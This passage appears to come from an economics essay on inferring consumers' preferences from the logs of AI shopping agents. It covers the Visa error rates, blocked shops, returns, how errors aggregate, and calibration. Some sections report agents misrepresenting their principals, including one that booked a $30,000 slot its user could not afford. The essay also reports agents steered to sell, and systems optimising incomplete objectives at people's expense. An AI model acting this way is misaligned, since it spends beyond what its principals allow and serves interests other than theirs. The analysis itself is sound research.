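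In the kind of auction that search engines use, the low-regret estimates had a typical error of 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods that assume equilibrium. Only the difference from the 30.6% method was statistically significant. Nisan and Noti also ran a truthful auction, where the low-regret method and averaging each player's bids both had an error of 23.4%. Assuming low regret, which is weaker than assuming equilibrium, therefore did not reduce accuracy, though errors of about a quarter are still large.

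The errors were also lopsided. Players with the lowest value kept overbidding and lost more than half of what the best single bid would have earned them, while those with the highest value lost less than 6%. Nisan and Noti suggest that the low-value players found it frustrating to keep losing. In the search engines' auction, the low-regret method estimated the lowest value at 137% of its true level on average, or about 29 coins instead of 21. If such a player paid 15 coins for a click, an analyst would calculate a surplus of 14 coins instead of 6.

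A losing agent's bids can be hard to interpret. The losing agent in Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price auctions couldn't have gained from any other bid, so it would have no regret whether the item was worth 50 cents or 5 cents to its user. Inferring the item's value from regret could therefore give only an upper limit.

Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, improved the estimates by assuming that players are more likely, but not certain, to behave in ways that bring low regret. Their method was more precise on their own auction data and on data from simple two-player games. Using further Bing data, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, found that low-regret methods predicted bids better than methods that assume equilibrium. The predictions improved again when the model allowed bidders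 to care about their ads' visibility as well as profit. An economist measuring welfare would still have to decide whether the advertisers really wanted visibility or were overpaying for it.

Search advertising suits these methods unusually well. The search engine knows the auction rules and everyone's bids, so it can rerun a day's auctions with a different bid. It also records clicks and payments, so the only unknown part of an advertiser's payoff is the value of a click, which probably doesn't change much in a week. A shopping agent's log doesn't record the payoff, because the buyer finds out whether the kettle suits her only after she gets it home. The amount she would pay can also change from one purchase to the next, as with the man who already owned the snowboard. And rerunning an agent's purchase with a different instruction requires access to the agent.

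### How much shopping agents buy

Few shopping agents could pay for things until recently. Fast Company's *Shop 'til you bot* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout, a feature for buying inside ChatGPT, in March 2026. Fewer than 30 of Shopify's millions of merchants had gone live with it. In June, a technology executive quoted in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. But no one is ready* (2026) said customers still couldn't easily get an agent to complete a purchase. In November, OpenAI launched a wallet that lets ChatGPT pay at retailers' own checkouts.

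Agents account for only 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide, according to a Bain & Company figure in Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*. Much larger numbers usually refer to purchases that AI influenced. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* cites a Salesforce forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales in the week of Black Friday, about a fifth of the total. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites an eMarketer forecast that purchases agents complete from start to finish will total $1.44 billion in US online retail in 2026. Counting influenced sales as agents' choices would therefore mostly capture choices that people made themselves.

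Survey estimates of how many people would let an agent buy without checking with them vary widely, probably because the survey questions differ. PYMNTS found that 6% of consumers would let an agent make a purchase on its own. In an Okta survey reported by Digiday, 31% said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, and 67% said they were unlikely to. Among early adopters, 62% were likely to. For now, unsupervised purchases probably come from unusually trusting customers, so analysts shouldn't assume that agents would serve other people equally well.

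### How often they get it wrong

The best-known error rate, 42.8%, comes from a test that the payments company Visa published in November 2026. Visa gave 22 AI models 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a TV, and three attempts at each. The simulated customer left important needs unsaid. In one task, the model had to find out about her budget, her gaming and the video format of her family recordings. To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if none was suitable.

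News reports have tended to overstate how often the models bought the wrong thing. Realtid, for instance, reports that the agent bought a product that didn't meet the user's requirements in more than half of the failed attempts. But Visa's figure of 54% also includes attempts in which the model bought something without uncovering all the requirements, and some of those purchases may have been suitable by luck. Since 42.8% of attempts failed, the models bought an unsuitable product in at most 23% of all attempts (54% of 42.8%). A customer who gets the right TV by luck has lost nothing, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that the agent knew what she wanted.

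The same model could also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Models passed all three attempts only 34.2% of the time. Given an overall pass rate of 57.2%, they must have had mixed results on at least a third of the combinations of model and task. The records of such an agent could make the same customer appear to want different things on different days. The five models that were most expensive to run passed 67% of attempts, while the five cheapest passed 50%. If richer customers use more expensive agents, their purchases may be better evidence of what they want than other people's.

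None of this shows how often agents make mistakes for real customers, who can describe their needs more fully or check an order before it goes through. Visa also hasn't tested checkout yet. But real mistakes can be expensive. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* recounts how Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a technology start-up, told an agent to find him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. An economist who saw only the agent's record would conclude that he was willing to pay at least that much.

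### Shops that agents can't enter

Economists can infer that a shopper preferred one shop to another only if she could have bought from both. Many shops keep agents out. According to etailment's *KI-Shopping-Agenten* (2026), Walmart and Sephora admit them, while Amazon, eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's restrict or block them. Coach lets them browse but not check out. Retailers also block agents by accident. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* explains that Meta's shopping agent, Muse, has run into anti-bot tests at Walmart, even though Walmart is a Meta partner.

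In TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*, the writer asked ChatGPT Agent to buy dental chews for his puppy. The agent got only an error page at Amazon but had no trouble using PetSmart's online store and checkout. Suppose he had let the agent choose the shop, and the chews cost $3 more at PetSmart. An analyst who assumed the agent could use both shops would conclude that he was willing to pay at least $3 extra to buy from PetSmart, even though he had tried Amazon first.

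The shop missing from an agent's options may well be the one most people would choose. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* reports that 59.7% of consumers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's website. Those shoppers could use AI for research and then go to Amazon themselves, but an outside agent couldn't have made the purchase there for them.

The products an agent can choose from can depend on whether it identifies itself as an agent. In a test for a company that sells tools for collecting web data, Juodis (2026, *Agentic Commerce*) tried to open product pages at ten US retailers. An agent that identified itself could read two of them, while the version that looked most like an ordinary browser could read five. Ten pages are too few to support much generalization about retailers, but the test shows that two agents with identical instructions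 can end up choosing from different shops.

Menus also change when retailers change which agents they admit. Digiday says Amazon is reportedly considering whether to let Muse back in. If it does, many of Muse's customers could start buying from Amazon without any change in their tastes. An analyst could allow for this if the agent's log recorded which shops had turned it away. She would then know more about the menu than she could in Kops and Tsakas's model, where nobody can see which options the agent is considering.

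Spending limits also narrow the options an agent can choose from. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. With a $50 cap, an agent can't buy a $60 kettle, even for a customer who would pay $80 for it. The cap reveals something about how far the customer trusts the agent, but an analyst who treated it as the customer's willingness to pay for the kettle would underestimate that by $30.

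### Who pays for a wrong order

Retailers have started to specify in advance whose purchase it is when an agent buys something. Best Buy's terms treat an agent's purchases as if the customer had made them, and Target's treat them as authorised by the customer. In TechCentral's *Visa lays groundwork for AI payments in South Africa*, Visa's head of risk for southern and east Africa similarly says that the consumer is the originating party whether a human or an agent starts the payment.

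These rules decide who owes the money. Suppose a customer's agent spends $600 on a TV that can't play her family videos, and she would have paid at most $450 for it. If she has to keep it, she is $150 worse off, even though the order is legally hers. She might avoid most of that loss by using another payment method. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox?* reports that American Express protects customers against some charges caused by agents' errors, and that Stripe covers certain purchases through its Link wallet. But the agent has made the same mistake whoever pays for it, so its choice of that TV is no better evidence of what she wanted.

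Terms like Target's could still improve the evidence indirectly, because a customer who has to pay for her agent's mistakes has more reason than a well-protected customer to check its orders and to delegate only the purchases it handles well.

### Returns, cancellations and overrides

A customer who sends something back has made a choice of her own, and made it after seeing the product. Suppose an agent buys a kettle for $60, and returning it for a full refund would cost the customer $8 in postage and trouble. She will gain by returning it if it is worth less than $52 to her. In general, if *p* is the price, *k* is the cost of a return and *v* is what the product is worth to her, keeping it shows that

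*v* ≥ *p* − *k*.

Her true surplus, *v* − *p*, is therefore at least −*k*. If she keeps the kettle, she has lost at most $8, however badly the agent misjudged her. The agent's purchase alone couldn't establish this limit, though we still can't tell whether she gained $1 or $40. The inference also requires her to discover any fault before the return deadline. It doesn't help with a nonrefundable flight, since canceling would cost her the full price.

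The data may not show who decided on a return or cancellation. According to etailment, a customer named Maia Bittner asked Muse to buy windscreen wipers from AutoZone. About 17 hours later, Muse reported that AutoZone had cancelled the order because of an unspecified error. An analyst could mistake this for a change of mind, although Bittner presumably still needed the wipers. Returns can be misread too. Inc. Russia reports that the agents Target approves can place orders and start returns with the customer's permission. If an agent returns a kettle because it has found a cheaper one, the return is another choice by the agent.

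Retailers may also struggle to tell how often customers return what agents buy. None of the merchants that PYMNTS studied could fully connect visits from AI to completed purchases. Even with perfect records, a comparison with ordinary shoppers could mislead. If customers returned 5% of what agents bought and 10% of what they bought themselves, agents might be better at choosing, or people might be using them for things that are rarely returned, such as toothpaste, and buying shoes themselves. The return rate would also leave out things that an agent should have bought but didn't.

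When customers review orders before they go through, an override can reveal a mistake that a return can't, such as booking the wrong flight. But customers may approve orders with hardly a look, or review only the ones that worry them. Those who override most often may also stop using the agent. Suppose an agent serves 80% of its customers well, and they override 5% of the orders it places for them, while the other 20% override half of theirs. If everyone places the same number of orders, the overall rate is 14%. If the dissatisfied customers all leave, the rate drops to 5%, although the agent hasn't improved.

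## What happens when agents' valuations are added up across a market

Returns and overrides can reveal an agent's mistakes one purchase at a time. A regulator weighing a merger needs a figure for the whole market, and the simplest one is total recorded surplus, the sum over every purchase. Because prices drop out of the error, the total is off by the agents' valuations minus their principals':

Σ (*aᵢ* − *vᵢ*), summed over all purchases *i*.

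Overvaluations and undervaluations often don't cancel out across a market, because agents that overvalue a hotel room are more likely to buy it. Suppose a room costs $100 and is worth $90 to each of 10,000 travellers. Half their agents value it at $110 and half at $70, so the valuations are right on average. Only the agents that value it at $110 book, so the total recorded surplus is $50,000, but the travellers have actually lost $50,000. The undervaluations don't offset this error because surplus is recorded only for rooms that are booked.

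### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

An analyst who can see every agent's valuation, including those of agents that didn't buy, has a better chance. She can average over the whole population, and then the errors may cancel. How well they cancel depends on whether the agents make their mistakes independently. If each agent's error has standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, then with *n* principals the variance of the average error is

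σ²/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) · ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the market grows, but the second doesn't. The table shows the typical error in the average when σ is $20. The last column shows the error if every agent overvalues the room by $5.

| Principals | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 | Shared bias of $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2.00 | $6.60 | $5.00 |
| 10,000 | $0.20 | $6.33 | $5.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.02 | $6.32 | $5.00 |

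Even with a correlation of only 0.1 between agents' errors, ten thousand agents give about as good an estimate of the average as ten independent ones. A correlation of this size would arise if each error combined a part common to all the agents, with a standard deviation of about $6, and an individual part with a standard deviation of about $19. The analyst couldn't detect the common part from the valuations alone, because it moves them all together and leaves the spread between them almost unchanged. Agents running on the same model tend to favour the same positions on a page and the same brands, so a correlation well above zero seems likely.

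A shared bias does less damage to comparisons. If agents overvalue every hotel by $5, an analyst will still correctly estimate how much more travellers value one hotel than another.

### Wrong rooms and wrong prices

Hadfield and Koh distinguish two ways that agents' errors can distort a market. At given prices, agents may buy the wrong things for their principals, just as people make mistakes when buying for themselves. These mistakes may also move prices, so that they no longer reflect how much people want one thing relative to another.

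Agents' errors can distort prices or put people in the wrong rooms, and either can happen without the other. Suppose 10,000 travellers need a room, and a quiet hotel and a central one have 5,000 rooms each. The travellers' preferences are spread evenly, from those who would pay $50 more for the quiet hotel to those who would pay $50 more for the central one. If agents represent these preferences accurately, the two hotels charge the same price and all the travellers get the hotel they prefer. Now suppose each agent misjudges its traveller's preference by $20, toward either hotel at random. The prices stay equal, but half of the 4,000 travellers whose preference is weaker than $20 end up in the wrong hotel. Those 2,000 travellers lose an average of $10 each, or $20,000 in all.

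If every agent overrates the central hotel by $5 instead, its rooms will cost $5 more than the quiet hotel's, because half the agents will choose the quiet hotel only at that price difference. Every traveller is still in the right hotel, but the price difference is wrong. A developer deciding where to build would conclude that the typical traveller will pay extra for a central location, when she is indifferent.

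Hadfield and Koh give two conditions under which prices would still be accurate. The market must be large enough that no single consumer has much effect on the price, and the agents' mistakes must be independent and average zero. These conditions do not prevent the first distortion, as the $20,000 loss shows. They also have to apply to the amounts that agents buy at each price, not just to their valuations. In the example where the room was worth $90 to everyone, the valuations were right on average. But if only 4,000 rooms were available, the 5,000 agents with valuations of $110 would bid the price up to $110, while faithful agents would have stopped at $90.

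Economists also expect prices to combine what traders know about the facts, and there is some evidence that prices do this imperfectly when the traders are AI agents. *Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning* (2026) proves that, in its model, prices do not even approximately reflect all of the traders' private information. In the experiments in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), the more capable agents brought prices close to the theoretical prediction when the information was easy to combine, but prices returned to 0.5 in the hard cases. Both papers are about what agents know, so they are only indirect evidence about whether prices reflect what principals want.

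### The first welfare theorem with delegates

The classic argument for trusting markets is the first welfare theorem. Under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that no other feasible outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. To see why, suppose there were such an outcome. Anyone better off in it could not have afforded their new bundle of goods, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle would cost at least as much as they had spent, because they could not have got an equally good one for less. The alternative would therefore cost more, at market prices, than everything the economy can supply, which is impossible.

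The first step fails if an agent did the buying, because the principal may have been able to afford something better that the agent passed over. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates the theorem for an economy with AI delegates. One of its conditions is that each delegate must either pursue exactly its principal's welfare or face an added cost that steers it to the choices that are best for the principal. Perrier suggests that liability, audits or disclosure could create this cost. The condition is very demanding, and it comes close to assuming that agents choose what is best for their principals, which is what an analyst would like to find out. If the condition fails, the market may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

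Perrier also derives a limit on how much a principal can lose. Let *W* be her welfare from a bundle, *U* the agent's objective, and *D* = *U* − *W* the difference, all on the same scale. If the agent chooses *x* when the best affordable bundle for her was *y*, then *U*(*x*) must be at least *U*(*y*). It follows that

*W*(*y*) − *W*(*x*) ≤ *D*(*x*) − *D*(*y*) ≤ 2 · max |*D*|.

An agent whose valuations are never off by more than $20 can therefore cost its principal at most $40 on a choice. That would take a hotel it overrated by $20 and a better one it underrated by $20. If the agent misjudges every option by the same amount, she loses nothing. (Staying at home is usually an option too, so an agent that overrates every hotel can still hurt her.)

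### When mistakes lower prices

Distorted choices can also leave consumers better off. Dai and Koh's *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (2024) studies persuasive advertising that raises how much selected people are willing to pay. Hadfield and Koh apply the idea to AI agents, because an agent that overvalues a product has the same effect on demand.

In Dai and Koh's main example, with the numbers scaled up, a single hotel faces 10,000 travellers whose valuations range evenly from $0 to $100. The hotel has no costs and charges $50. Half the travellers book, the hotel earns $250,000 and the travellers' surplus is $125,000. Now suppose someone who wants to help consumers can choose which travellers to persuade. The best plan is to persuade everyone who values the room at between about $7 and $27 to pay up to $27. The hotel can then sell about 9,260 rooms at $27 and earn the same $250,000, so it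 has no reason to charge $50.

True surplus nearly doubles, to about $247,000, before subtracting the cost of the persuasion. Travellers who would have booked anyway save $23 each, but nearly 2,000 people pay $27 for a room that is worth less to them, losing about $19,000 in total. Total recorded surplus would be $266,000, which is too high by that $19,000 but correctly indicates that travellers as a whole gained.

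This result depends on who controls the mistakes. When Dai and Koh let the seller choose whom to persuade, the price rises to about $82. The consumer-friendly plan requires errors of a particular size for particular people, which agents are unlikely to produce by accident. The example still shows that an analyst can't measure the harm to consumers by adding up agents' mistakes at current prices.

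Better agents also do not always lower prices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) presents a model in which people comparing a premium product with a middling one pay too little attention to the difference in quality, which keeps prices down. An agent that gives quality its full weight can allow the sellers of both products to charge more, if the cheap alternative it also considers is a poor enough substitute.

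*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) simulates a market in which two sellers choose their markups and how confusingly to describe their fees. An AI buyer with a calculator picked the best offer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for one that received verified totals. The buyer with the calculator also did better when Ning gave every combination of seller strategies equal weight. But when the sellers could respond to the buyer, the lowest consumer surplus consistent with their incentives was about 33 units with the calculator and 53 with the totals. Average accuracy doesn't capture whether the remaining errors come at prices that sellers find profitable. The ranking is uncertain, though, because the advantage of the totals ranged from −13 to 34 units when Ning resampled the scenarios and solved the market again.

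### Choosing the policy with the largest total

A platform may use total recorded surplus to choose between policies, such as ten ways of ranking hotels. The policy with the highest total will often be one that the errors happened to favour. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the value of the chosen option therefore falls short of its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

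Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *c* be the policy with the highest estimate and *b* the one that is truly best. Write *T* for a policy's true value and *E* for its estimate. Then

*E*(*c*) − *T*(*c*) ≥ *E*(*c*) − *T*(*b*) ≥ *E*(*b*) − *T*(*b*).

The first step holds because no policy is truly better than *b*, and the second because no policy has a higher estimate than *c*. The last expression averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the chosen policy's overstatement averages at least zero.

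Smith and Winkler calculate how much the best-looking of several equally good policies is overestimated when the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two policies, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. If a platform compares ten equally good rankings using 10,000 principals whose agents err independently, and each ranking's average is typically off by 20 cents, the winner looks about 31 cents per principal too good. If the agents' errors instead have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, but are still independent across rankings, the overestimate is almost $10 per principal. The platform would then report a total gain of about $97,000 from a ranking no better than the others.

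The overstatement is smaller when the policies' true values differ, because the policy with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. But it falls more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction raises the average overstatement from 0.22 to 0.54. The overstatement also depends on which errors are correlated. If agents share errors, each policy's estimate is noisier. But if the same error affects every policy's estimate, it can't help one policy beat another, so the overstatement is smaller.

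Picking the option with the highest estimate may still be the best choice available, in which case the only mistake is believing the estimate. Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. Ben-Haim asks where those prior expectations would come from. A platform that has tested many rankings could base its expectations on past results, at least if it had measured the true gains and not just the recorded ones.

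A platform can choose the wrong policy when one of the options changes the agents' errors. Suppose it can either pay for soundproofing, which makes each stay worth $4 more to guests, or put a badge on its listings, which leads agents to value each stay $10 more but does nothing for guests. If the platform compares total recorded surplus, it will choose the badge, and collecting more data would only make it more confident in that choice.

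### What the valuations leave out

Agents can also value correctly everything they consider and still leave out things that people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out what happens when a powerful system optimises an incomplete objective. They make four main assumptions:

- People care about several attributes of the world, and more of any of them makes people better off.
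- The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level.
- The objective rises with some of these attributes and ignores the others.
- The system keeps going until the objective is as high as it can be, or increases it without limit.

If the process settles down, every ignored attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the system could still give up a little of that attribute for more of something in the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the exact condition under which this becomes disastrous. For every level of welfare, however low, each attribute must be bounded above and below across the feasible states that are at least that good. If so, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes people below any given level of welfare, provided that the minimum for an ignored attribute is low enough. Diminishing returns usually make the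 condition hold, because each further gain in the favoured attributes is worth less while the sacrifice in the others keeps growing.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, for a total of 16, and the system's objective includes only the first two. If the system shifts resources evenly, welfare first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. But the system continues until the first two are at about 7.1 and the others are at zero, if that is their minimum, and welfare has fallen to 14.1.

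For a hotel platform, the ignored attributes might include privacy, or tourists' effects on a neighbourhood. A platform that used total recorded surplus once, to choose between two rankings, would be far from meeting the theorem's conditions, but one that let software adjust every detail of its pages for years to raise that total would be much closer. As the rise from 16 to 20 shows, pursuing an incomplete objective can do some good before it does harm, and a platform can't tell from the objective alone when this changes.

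Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that there are two ways to avoid this problem. If the system holds the ignored attributes constant, every gain in a suitably chosen objective is a gain for people. People can also keep revising the objective to cover the attributes that matter most to them at the time, which works if the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too much between revisions. Both approaches require someone to know what the objective leaves out, and no one can learn that from agents' valuations.

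### Whose wants count for more

Some agents understand their principals better than others do, so adding up their valuations can undercount what people with weaker agents want. Suppose 4,000 travellers with good agents would each gain $10 from quieter rooms, and 6,000 with weaker agents would each gain $10 from late check-in. The good agents' valuations reflect the full $10, but the weaker agents' valuations reflect only $5 because those agents partly fall back on what a typical traveller wants. The platform therefore records a gain of $40,000 from quieter rooms and $30,000 from late check-in, although the true gain from late check-in is $60,000.

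The weaker agents have in effect halved their principals' weight in the total. Economists sometimes weight people differently, for instance by counting a dollar for more when it goes to someone poor, but here the weights depend on who has the better agent. The total already favors richer people because they can pay more, and it will favor them further if they can afford better agents. The total also doesn't reflect differences in bargaining skill, because when a stronger agent gets a better price from a weaker one, as happened in Project Deal, one principal gains what the other loses.

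How well an agent represents someone may depend on how much data she has left behind. *Who are you?* (2026) describes how AI clones, also called digital twins, can draw on public speech and writing as well as interviews and surveys. Some people have far more of this material than others. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) models how clones could affect a matching market such as dating. In the model, each person is a point in a space with one dimension for each attribute of her personality, and her clone is the same point plus random noise in every dimension. She wants a partner whose point is as close to hers as possible. She can meet a few people herself, or a platform can compare her clone with any number of others and match her with the person whose clone is closest.

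In an unlimited pool, the platform could find a clone that matches a user's own clone perfectly, but the person it represents would not be a perfect match for her. Liang proves that meeting some finite number of people always gives a better match than searching clones, however many the platform searches. With a single attribute on a scale from −1 to 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, it takes 17 meetings, and with enough attributes it takes only two. In a simulation with 10,000 clones and more noise, two meetings did better once there were about 150 attributes. This is the optimizer's curse for one person, because the platform would record a nearly perfect match when her partner was on average hardly closer to her than a stranger picked at random.

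The result matters most for choices that depend on many attributes that don't predict one another. Liang suggests that buying a home may be one such choice. A larger pool of clones improves the match only up to a point, but more accurate clones can bring it arbitrarily close to perfect.

Liang then divides the candidates into two groups of equal size that differ only in how much data the platform has about them. The data-rich group's clones are less noisy, so in a large pool the closest clone is more likely to come from that group. Suppose there are two attributes and every candidate is within 1 unit of the person searching. If the two clones' combined noise in each attribute has a standard deviation of 1 for data-rich candidates and 2 for data-poor ones, Liang's formula gives the data-rich group 77% of the matches. With ten attributes, its share rises above 99%. An analyst who read these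 matches as revealed preferences would conclude that people strongly prefer partners who share a lot of personal data, although the two groups are equally compatible with the person searching.

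## Combining agents' choices with other evidence about their principals

A larger log won't help an analyst find an error that all the agents share. To correct the agents' valuations, the analyst needs some evidence from the principals themselves, who have often already supplied it. If a principal told her agent that she wanted a quiet room, the platform could save that instruction with the booking.

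### Saving what the principal said

Gupta tested how much such a record would help, using two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. The models chose travel, cloud computing or workflow software options for simulated customers of four types, each with its own numerical weights for what mattered. From a log of 4,800 requests, Gupta tried to work out whether a group of customers would gain more from added capacity or from added flexibility. Gupta made 36 such comparisons, varying the model, the product, the mix of customers and the detail of the log. In every comparison, the range of differences consistent with the log included zero, so Gupta could not tell from the log which change would help the customers more.

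Better agents would not have solved the problem, because even a program that always picked the best option for the customer left every comparison unsettled. Mini picked that option 73% of the time and Nano 56%. More data might have settled some of the comparisons, because Gupta used a deliberately cautious method. A less cautious method, which gave a single best estimate each time, favoured the wrong investment in six of the 36 comparisons.

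In a follow-up, the models reported which of the customer's four weights was largest, and they were right every time. Each model's reports settled three of nine comparisons, while the same number of choices settled none. The reports would probably have settled more if Gupta's calculation had not had to allow for possible errors in them. A simple program that read the weights directly from the request needed no such allowance, and its output settled seven of the nine. A platform may therefore learn more by saving a principal's instruction than by having the agent summarise it.

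The customers and their preferences were synthetic, and the follow-up used only 12 distinct prompts. Real principals rarely give numerical weights, though researchers can sometimes get something similar. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) had people describe in their own words which roles they would like, and a language model turned the descriptions into utilities. The model might misread a description, which brings back the uncertainty that Gupta's program avoided.

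Whoever asks the questions can also influence the answers. In a simulation in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), buyers did slightly worse when the model questioning them was told to omit an important feature of a rival product, but a mild commercial incentive had no effect.

Gupta proposes a "decision receipt" that separately records what the agent did, what the customer told it, what it inferred, and what the customer later confirmed. The receipt would also record the versions of the agent and of the page it used. Computing costs are trivial (about $1.50 for both experiments), so the main drawback is the risk to privacy. Hotels could use the receipts to set prices.

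### Calibrating on a sample of principals

An instruction to find a quiet room doesn't show how many dollars the quiet is worth. To correct agents' valuations, an analyst can subtract their average error in a random sample of principals, as with the hotel rooms that agents overvalued by $15 on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) worked out the statistics for problems of this kind in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. If *a* is an agent's valuation and *v* is its principal's own, the estimate of the average principal's valuation is

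(mean of *a* over all agents) − (mean of *a* − *v* over the sample).

Suppose a very large number of agents value a kettle at $50 on average. An analyst samples 400 of their principals and measures their own valuations, perhaps by having them make real choices at various prices. In this sample, the agent's valuation exceeds the principal's by $8 on average, with a standard deviation of $40, so the corrected mean is $42. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the sample, because the average over so many agents is almost exact. The standard error is 40/√400, or $2, so a 95% confidence interval extends about $4 either side of $42. Halving that margin would take a sample of 1,600 principals.

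The correction also removes errors that the agents share. If every agent overvalues kettles by $5, the sample will include the same $5.

The agents' figures save effort only if they track people's own valuations closely enough. If principals' valuations had a standard deviation of $60, a survey that ignored the agents would need 900 people to be as precise. If the standard deviation were only $30, the survey alone would give a margin of error of about $3, and using the agents' figures would make the estimate less precise.

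*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement that gives the predictions less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight and a very large number of agents, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between agents' and principals' figures. With a correlation of 0.8, a sample of 400 is as precise as an ordinary survey of about 1,100. With a correlation of 0.2, the average for digital twins in the studies by Peng and colleagues, it is only as precise as a survey of 417.

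Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They asked Americans and GPT-5.4 to choose between pairs of life stories, and the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. This could help an analyst estimate how people rank many options. It would not help the analyst estimate how much each principal values a single kettle if the model gave every principal the same figure.

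The method can also correct a demand curve, one price at a time. If no agent would pay $60 for the kettle but 10% of the sampled principals would, the corrected demand at $60 is 10%. The analyst must sample from all principals, not just buyers, because a sample of buyers leaves out everyone whose agent wrongly declined to buy the kettle.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew the right answers. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 449 human-labeled images alone, or 189 combined with a model's predictions. When they treated the predictions as facts, their confidence intervals missed the right answer in every application.

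### When the correction fails

The sample has to represent the principals whose valuations the analyst is correcting. Suppose agents overvalue the kettle by $12 for half the principals and by $4 for the other half, so the true average error is $8. If people in the first group are three times as likely to answer, perhaps because they are annoyed, the average error in the sample will be $10, and the corrected mean will be $40 instead of $42. A larger sample with the same imbalance will make the analyst more confident in that estimate without making it more accurate.

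If the imbalance comes from something the analyst can see, such as age, she can give more weight to underrepresented people. If people respond because of the error itself, reweighting may not work. Song and colleagues simulated a similar problem with housing data by making expensive homes more likely to be in the sample. Every method they tried was biased, including the ordinary one that uses no predictions.

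An agent that remembers a principal's survey answers may value the kettle correctly for her but still be wrong for people outside the survey. Song and colleagues call this problem double-dipping. In one of their tests, a model was trained partly on the same data they then used to correct it, and the 90% confidence intervals for three of the four quantities they estimated contained the right answer only about half the time. The analyst therefore has to keep the calibration answers away from the agents.

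A model update makes the old correction obsolete. Suppose a new model values the kettle at $55 on average, although nobody's tastes have changed. The average error is now $13, so an analyst who still subtracts $8 will get $47 instead of $42. She can see that the agents' average rose by $5 but can't tell from the log whether people want kettles more.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' method can allow for some changes over time. They used hand-labelled images from 2013 to correct an automatic count of plankton in 2014, although the proportion of plankton had changed. This worked because they could assume the classifier would treat an image of plankton the same way in both years. Updating an agent's model breaks the corresponding assumption, because the new model may treat the same customer differently.

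The analyst may not need a new survey after every model update. If she has kept the 400 principals' requests as well as their answers, she can measure the new model's error by running it on the old requests. But this works only while people's tastes stay the same and they keep writing similar requests.

### Giving agents to some people and not others

Calibration measures the errors in agents' valuations but not how agents change people's lives. To measure these effects, Zhang and colleagues propose experiments and surveys in the labour market, where agents might choose workers' hours.

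In the simplest design, a platform gives randomly chosen workers access to an agent. Suppose those with access work 1.2 hours more a week on average than those without. This average includes workers who have access but never use the agent. If 60% of those with access use it, and access doesn't affect the rest, the users work an average of two hours more a week than they would have without it. The experiment doesn't show whether the users are better off, because the agent may have found them shifts they wanted or pushed them into shifts they didn't.

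Records of recommendations and overrides help separate the agent's influence on the hours booked from the worker's. If an agent proposed 45 hours and the worker cut them to 38, a record of only the 38 would hide the disagreement. The platform can also show an urgent message about unfilled shifts to a random subset of agents. If those agents book more hours than the others, the message must be the cause, since the two groups of workers had the same preferences on average.

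Overrides are weaker evidence when workers can't tell that anything is wrong. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) warns that people may struggle to tell advice that serves them from advice that serves a sponsor, particularly when the promotion is part of the conversation. A low override rate could mean either that the agent is faithful or that it is persuasive. Zhang and colleagues would therefore add surveys of how many hours workers want, along with repeated measures of fatigue, health and sense of control.

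Companies can already run large randomised trials. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments at an online retailer with between 30,000 and 13 million subjects each, though they were designed to measure sales productivity. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes a trial with outcomes closer to welfare. It would randomly assign shoppers to an agent that serves the buyer, the same agent with instructions to sell, or a specialist sales model, and would count returns, complaints and poor fits as well as revenue.

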